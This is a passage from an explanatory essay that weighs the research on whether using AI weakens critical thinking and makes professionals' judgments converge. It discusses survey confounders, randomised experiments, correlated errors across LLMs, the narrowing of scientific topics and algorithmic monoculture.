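The paper doesn't make clear how overconfident that made them, because it gives two accuracy figures for the profit problem in the third survey. One table shows 11 of 23 people answering correctly (48%), while another gives 13%, which would be three people. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, an earlier account by Hümmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025), reports a gap of 81 percentage points between belief and accuracy, which matches the 13% figure. The gap would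 be 46 points if accuracy were 48%.

Even the 46-point figure may be misleading, because the researchers meant only ChatGPT users to answer whether the solution was correct, but the accuracy figures cover everyone who answered. If people who worked without ChatGPT made most of the mistakes, the ChatGPT users could have been right to feel confident.

### Why less thought and more AI can go together

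Easy tasks could produce a link between confidence in AI and less critical thinking even if AI had no effect on anyone. Suppose people think critically on 30% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones, whether or not they trust the AI. Naturally, they trust it more on the easy tasks:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Tasks with critical thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence in the AI | 80 | 20 | 40 of 100 |
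| Low confidence in the AI | 20 | 80 | 70 of 100 |

A survey would find a gap of 30 percentage points. Lee and colleagues accounted for whether people wanted a draft, information or advice, and for how confident they were that they could do the task themselves. These factors only partly capture how difficult the task was, and Lee and colleagues suggest that future studies measure difficulty directly.

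Personality could have the same effect. People who like quick answers may use AI more, and may reflect less even without it. Lee and colleagues allowed for this by asking people how much they generally reflect on their work, but that measure was also self-reported. Comparing each person's three examples only with one another would remove the effect of stable differences between people, but not of differences between the tasks.

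The effect could also run the other way. Someone who checks an AI's answer carefully may find a mistake and lose confidence in it. Since people rated their confidence after the task, the survey would record low confidence alongside careful checking, even though the checking came first.

Self-reports also introduce errors. Dolan (2025) describes research in which people using AI scored higher on logical reasoning tests than people working alone, but overestimated how well they had done. In a survey of 2,000 adults reported by Digi24's *Utilizatorii serviciilor de inteligență artificială*, 59% agreed to some extent that AI makes people less intelligent, yet respondents tended to think it had improved their own abilities. About 86% said AI regularly let them do tasks they couldn't otherwise do, but almost four in five thought they could perform as well without it. Most respondents therefore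 seem to have given conflicting answers.

People can also report their effort accurately but misjudge what it achieved. The dermatology physicians who gave up correct answers after reading an LLM's citations could honestly have said they had thought critically, because they had examined evidence.

### A design that could separate the causes

Random assignment controls for both personality and task difficulty if everyone does the same tasks. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* (2026) describes three such experiments by Grace Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 participants. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of these people had a chatbot to help. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved fewer of these and skipped more, although skipping earned them nothing.

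These experiments are much better evidence of cause than a survey, but each lasted about 15 minutes and tested arithmetic or reading comprehension. People may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the chatbot. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) identifies a particular need for studies that follow adults and professionals over time.

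The long trials that Wang and Baiocchi propose would meet that need if researchers assigned participants at random and recorded which options and evidence professionals considered. To test the effect of confidence separately, researchers could show everyone the same AI answers but randomly vary whether people first learn how often the AI is right on that kind of case. Researchers could also ask participants afterwards how critically they had thought, to see how closely these self-reports match what people did.

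## Whether professionals who use the same AI reach more similar conclusions

A profession can end up considering fewer alternatives even if each member thinks as carefully as before, because they may all be getting the same advice. For example, consultants who used GPT-4 for the shoe task produced ideas that were more alike than those of consultants who didn't use it.

Suppose ten doctors each diagnose the lawyer who has abdominal pain and many patients like him. Working alone, each doctor is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. For a typical patient, two doctors are wrong and the other eight outvote them. A majority vote, with a coin toss for ties, is right about 98% of the time. Now suppose all ten follow an AI that is right 90% of the time. Each doctor makes half as many mistakes as before, but all ten make the same ones, so the majority vote is wrong for 10% of patients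 instead of about 2%.

Doctors seldom vote on a diagnosis, though. If each patient sees only one doctor, the AI has halved the number of misdiagnoses, and it does no extra harm that doctors share the remaining mistakes. Shared mistakes do matter when a patient asks for a second opinion, because a second doctor who follows the same AI would repeat a wrong diagnosis, while an independent one would have an 80% chance of correcting it.

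### Groups that receive the same advice

*Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) argues that tools for finding and interpreting information will make individuals more accurate but threaten the variety that makes groups accurate. An experiment published in 2021 by Andreas Fügener and colleagues supports this, though not with professionals. *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, by Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, explains that the participants were 458 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each sorted 100 images, such as photographs of dogs, into one of ten classes. One group worked alone, a second saw an AI's recommendation, and a third also saw how certain the AI was. The AI was right on 77 of the images.

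The advice made individuals more accurate, but their answers converged. They lost some of what the researchers call "unique human knowledge", which is what people know and the AI does not. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta later fitted straight lines to the data to estimate how often one person or a group of ten would be right, depending on the AI's certainty. Their equations give these results:

| AI's certainty | One person alone | One person with AI | Ten people alone | Ten people with AI |
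|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 56% | 54% | 81% | 53% |
| 77% | 68% | 81% | 87% | 84% |
| 95% | 73% | 94% | 89% | 99% |

When the AI's confidence was 77%, its advice improved an individual's accuracy by 13 percentage points but reduced a group's by about three. The group's loss was much larger on images where the AI's confidence was low. On those images, adding nine people raised accuracy by 25 points without the advice, but not at all when everyone had the same advice. When the AI's confidence was close to 100%, the group was more accurate with the advice.

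Seeing the AI's certainty made almost no difference to individual accuracy, and Fügener and colleagues conclude that it brought no meaningful improvement. But their equations suggest that it helped groups. At 77% certainty, ten people who saw it would be right 87% of the time, as often as ten people working alone. At 40%, they would be right 62% of the time instead of 53%. People may have used it to decide when to keep their own answers. In the 2021 simulations, personalising the advice also worked well for both individuals and groups.

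Sorting photographs requires little of the knowledge that differs between professionals. Specialists might keep more of their own knowledge, like the dermatologists whose judgments barely shifted toward their AI's, or they might have more of it to lose.

### Whether different AI systems make different mistakes

Colleagues could preserve some variety by using different AI systems, if those systems made different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three LLMs (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77 (0 means no relationship, and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly). Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

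If several estimates are unbiased and equally accurate, the value of averaging them depends on this correlation:

equivalent number of independent estimates = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Here n is the number of estimates and r is the correlation between their errors. Three LLMs whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent LLMs, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent people.

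However, the correlation doesn't prove that the models share biases. Two forecasters who each put an event at about 50% will both be too low if it happens and too high if it doesn't, even if they reached that figure in different ways. The human range also comes from earlier research that used different questions. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that different models make similar errors, especially larger models and those from the same company, and concludes that using several models is "not a panacea".

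Spiro then looked for signs that human forecasters had adopted the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. On 179 questions that were open before and after, the community's forecasts moved toward the LLMs' answers, but their shared movement toward the truth could explain this. The test was weak because some of the later forecasts came from as early as February 2023, when few people would have used LLMs for long, and because the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The forecasters were also more accurate than all three models, so they had little reason to follow them.

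### Scientists and the ideas AI proposes

Scientists, like consultants, need to explore different ideas as well as agree on right answers. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted before journal review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. An LLM extracted the research puzzle, its background and the authors' hypotheses from each paper. The researchers asked 26 AI models for hypotheses, giving them only the puzzle and background. In total, 6,749 scientists rated AI hypotheses about their own papers for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and indicated whether they would adopt them.

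The researchers measured the breadth of the hypotheses with the same kind of software that compared the consultants' ideas. Hypotheses from ordinary chat models were the most alike. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, covered a wider range, and it was unclear from the data whether that range was narrower than the scientists'. The result is therefore evidence against ordinary chat models, not against AI in general. The models date from 2025 or earlier and are much weaker than today's best, so the word "contemporary" in the title no longer describes them.

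Every model was less likely than the scientists to propose a null hypothesis, a claim that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Null hypotheses matter for openness because they include the possibility that a favoured idea is wrong. Bao and colleagues suggest that models rarely propose them because scientists rarely publish null results. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models, since the scientists' hypotheses came from finished papers and some scientists may have written theirs after finding no effect.

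Scientists were more willing to adopt AI ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas as less novel. If they chose research projects in the same way, each scientist might explore less while the group remained as varied as before. But the survey recorded only their stated willingness, not what they went on to study.

Bao and colleagues analysed about 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 to see whether research itself had changed. The share of papers whose abstracts contained no null claim had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release, more sharply in medicine, where scientists use more AI. The range of topics in medicine first grew and later shrank. LLMs may not have caused these patterns, because the COVID-19 pandemic also changed medical research during those years. And if scientists used LLMs to write their abstracts, null results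 could have disappeared from the abstracts while remaining in the papers.

The paper's broader warnings rest on a simulation in which more AI use lets a field produce more studies but also makes their errors more alike, adds a shared bias and suppresses null results. A mixture of human and AI work gave the best outcome, with less AI in fields that already had many studies. On a scale where 1 means no error, a field's knowledge scored 0.76 when AI did not suppress null results and 0.47 when it did. Bao and colleagues built the harms into the model, so the simulation shows their consequences but does not measure how large they are in practice.

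### More papers on fewer topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied a longer period, from 1980 to 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They used a language model to identify the 310,957 papers that had used AI among 41.3 million in six natural sciences. Most of the period came before LLMs, and common AI methods included neural networks that classify images. These tools analyse data and don't necessarily recommend a conclusion, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI recommendations.

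The researchers represented each paper's topic as a point in a space with 768 dimensions. They drew random batches of papers and measured the "knowledge extent" of each batch, roughly the diameter of the region it covered. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others, and AI papers covered a narrower range in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Data availability seems to be a major reason, because AI is easiest to use where data is already plentiful.

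Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study by 4.63%, based on a comparison of papers that use AI with other papers. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so the figure does not show that science as a whole narrowed by that much. As with the consultants' ideas, some of the difference may come from shared wording, since many AI papers describe the same methods.

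Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. The researchers take this as a sign that scientists concentrate on popular problems without engaging with one another. Yet papers that built on an AI paper covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than those that built on a non-AI paper. An AI method useful to both geologists and biologists would produce both results.

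Individual scientists seem to benefit from using AI. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used it published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't. Junior scientists who used it led their first project after an expected 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 for those who didn't. If AI caused these gains, scientists would have a strong incentive to use it even if their field became narrower. However, in their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues counted anyone with at least one AI paper as a user, so scientists who wrote more papers had more chances to be counted. The differences in papers and citations remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause.

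### When convergence is an improvement

Differences between professionals are often just errors. Without AI, the sepsis physicians chose widely different treatments. If an AI had led them all to the best one, the loss of variety would have been good for patients.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend consistency even in the extreme case where every employer uses the same algorithm to rank applicants. Critics worry that such an algorithm would shut the same people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. Once the first employer hires the top-ranked applicant, the applicant ranked second becomes the next employer's first choice. The algorithm can still affect which ten people miss out, but a single ranking may make discrimination easier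 to detect.

Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about information more convincing. Several equally good algorithms can together use more information than one, and they are more likely to give unfamiliar kinds of applicants a chance. Similarly, if every doctor follows an AI's advice to avoid a treatment, nobody learns whether the advice was right. A single algorithm that combined all the others could perform at least as well as they do separately, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether anyone could build it. In 2021, Raghavan helped to formalise the case against shared algorithms. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises that work as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still lead to worse outcomes overall than independent evaluators who make more random errors.

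Independent judgments are useful only if they differ where one of them is wrong. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared two procedures using ten existing datasets, four of them medical. In the first, a person saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the second, the person and the AI judged the case separately, and another person who hadn't seen the AI's answer settled any disagreement. The second procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed the additional person in 22% to 49% of cases, so some of the gain came from extra work. The researchers simulated this procedure by combining answers people had already given and didn't test it in a workplace.

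The second person's decisions reveal how independent people's errors are:

| First person and AI disagreed | Person who saw the AI's advice | Independent second person |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Adopted its answer in 34% of cases | Agreed with it in 71% |
| AI wrong | Kept their own correct answer in 80% | Rejected the AI's answer in 47% |

When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided with the AI slightly more than half the time. Cases that mislead an AI tend to mislead people too, as the lung pathologists' results also suggested. The ten doctors in the earlier example would therefore probably lose less by sharing an AI than calculated. The independent procedure still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

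### How to tell good convergence from bad

A fall in variety can't show by itself whether a profession is getting better or worse. When professionals estimate a number, researchers can separate individual accuracy from group accuracy:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of their average + spread of their estimates

Suppose four pathologists estimate that 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, and the true figure is 42%. Their average is 45%. The table shows what happens if all four then adopt an AI's estimate:

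| | Squared error of individuals | Squared error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 134 | 9 |
| All adopt the AI's estimate of 50% | 64 | 64 |
| All adopt the AI's estimate of 44% | 4 | 4 |

Both AI estimates eliminate the spread in the pathologists' estimates. The 44% estimate improves individual and group accuracy, while the 50% estimate makes individual pathologists more accurate on average but makes the group's average less accurate. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on whether a hospital relies on one pathologist per sample or combines several opinions.

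To distinguish these outcomes, researchers would need to have several professionals judge the same cases with and without the AI, and to establish the correct answers independently. They could then check whether agreement grew only where the AI was right or also where it was wrong. The most worrying sign would be that correct minority opinions disappeared, for example if the one doctor in ten who would have suspected cirrhosis instead accepted the AI's diagnosis of an ulcer along with everyone else. Researchers would also have to record which options each professional considered.

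Research topics are harder to judge because nobody knows in advance which neglected question would have led to a discovery. Hao and colleagues concede that overlapping work can help scientists replicate and extend results. A funder could randomly offer some research teams access to an AI system, then track for several years how many of each team's findings others confirmed and how often the team started a line of work that nobody else was pursuing.
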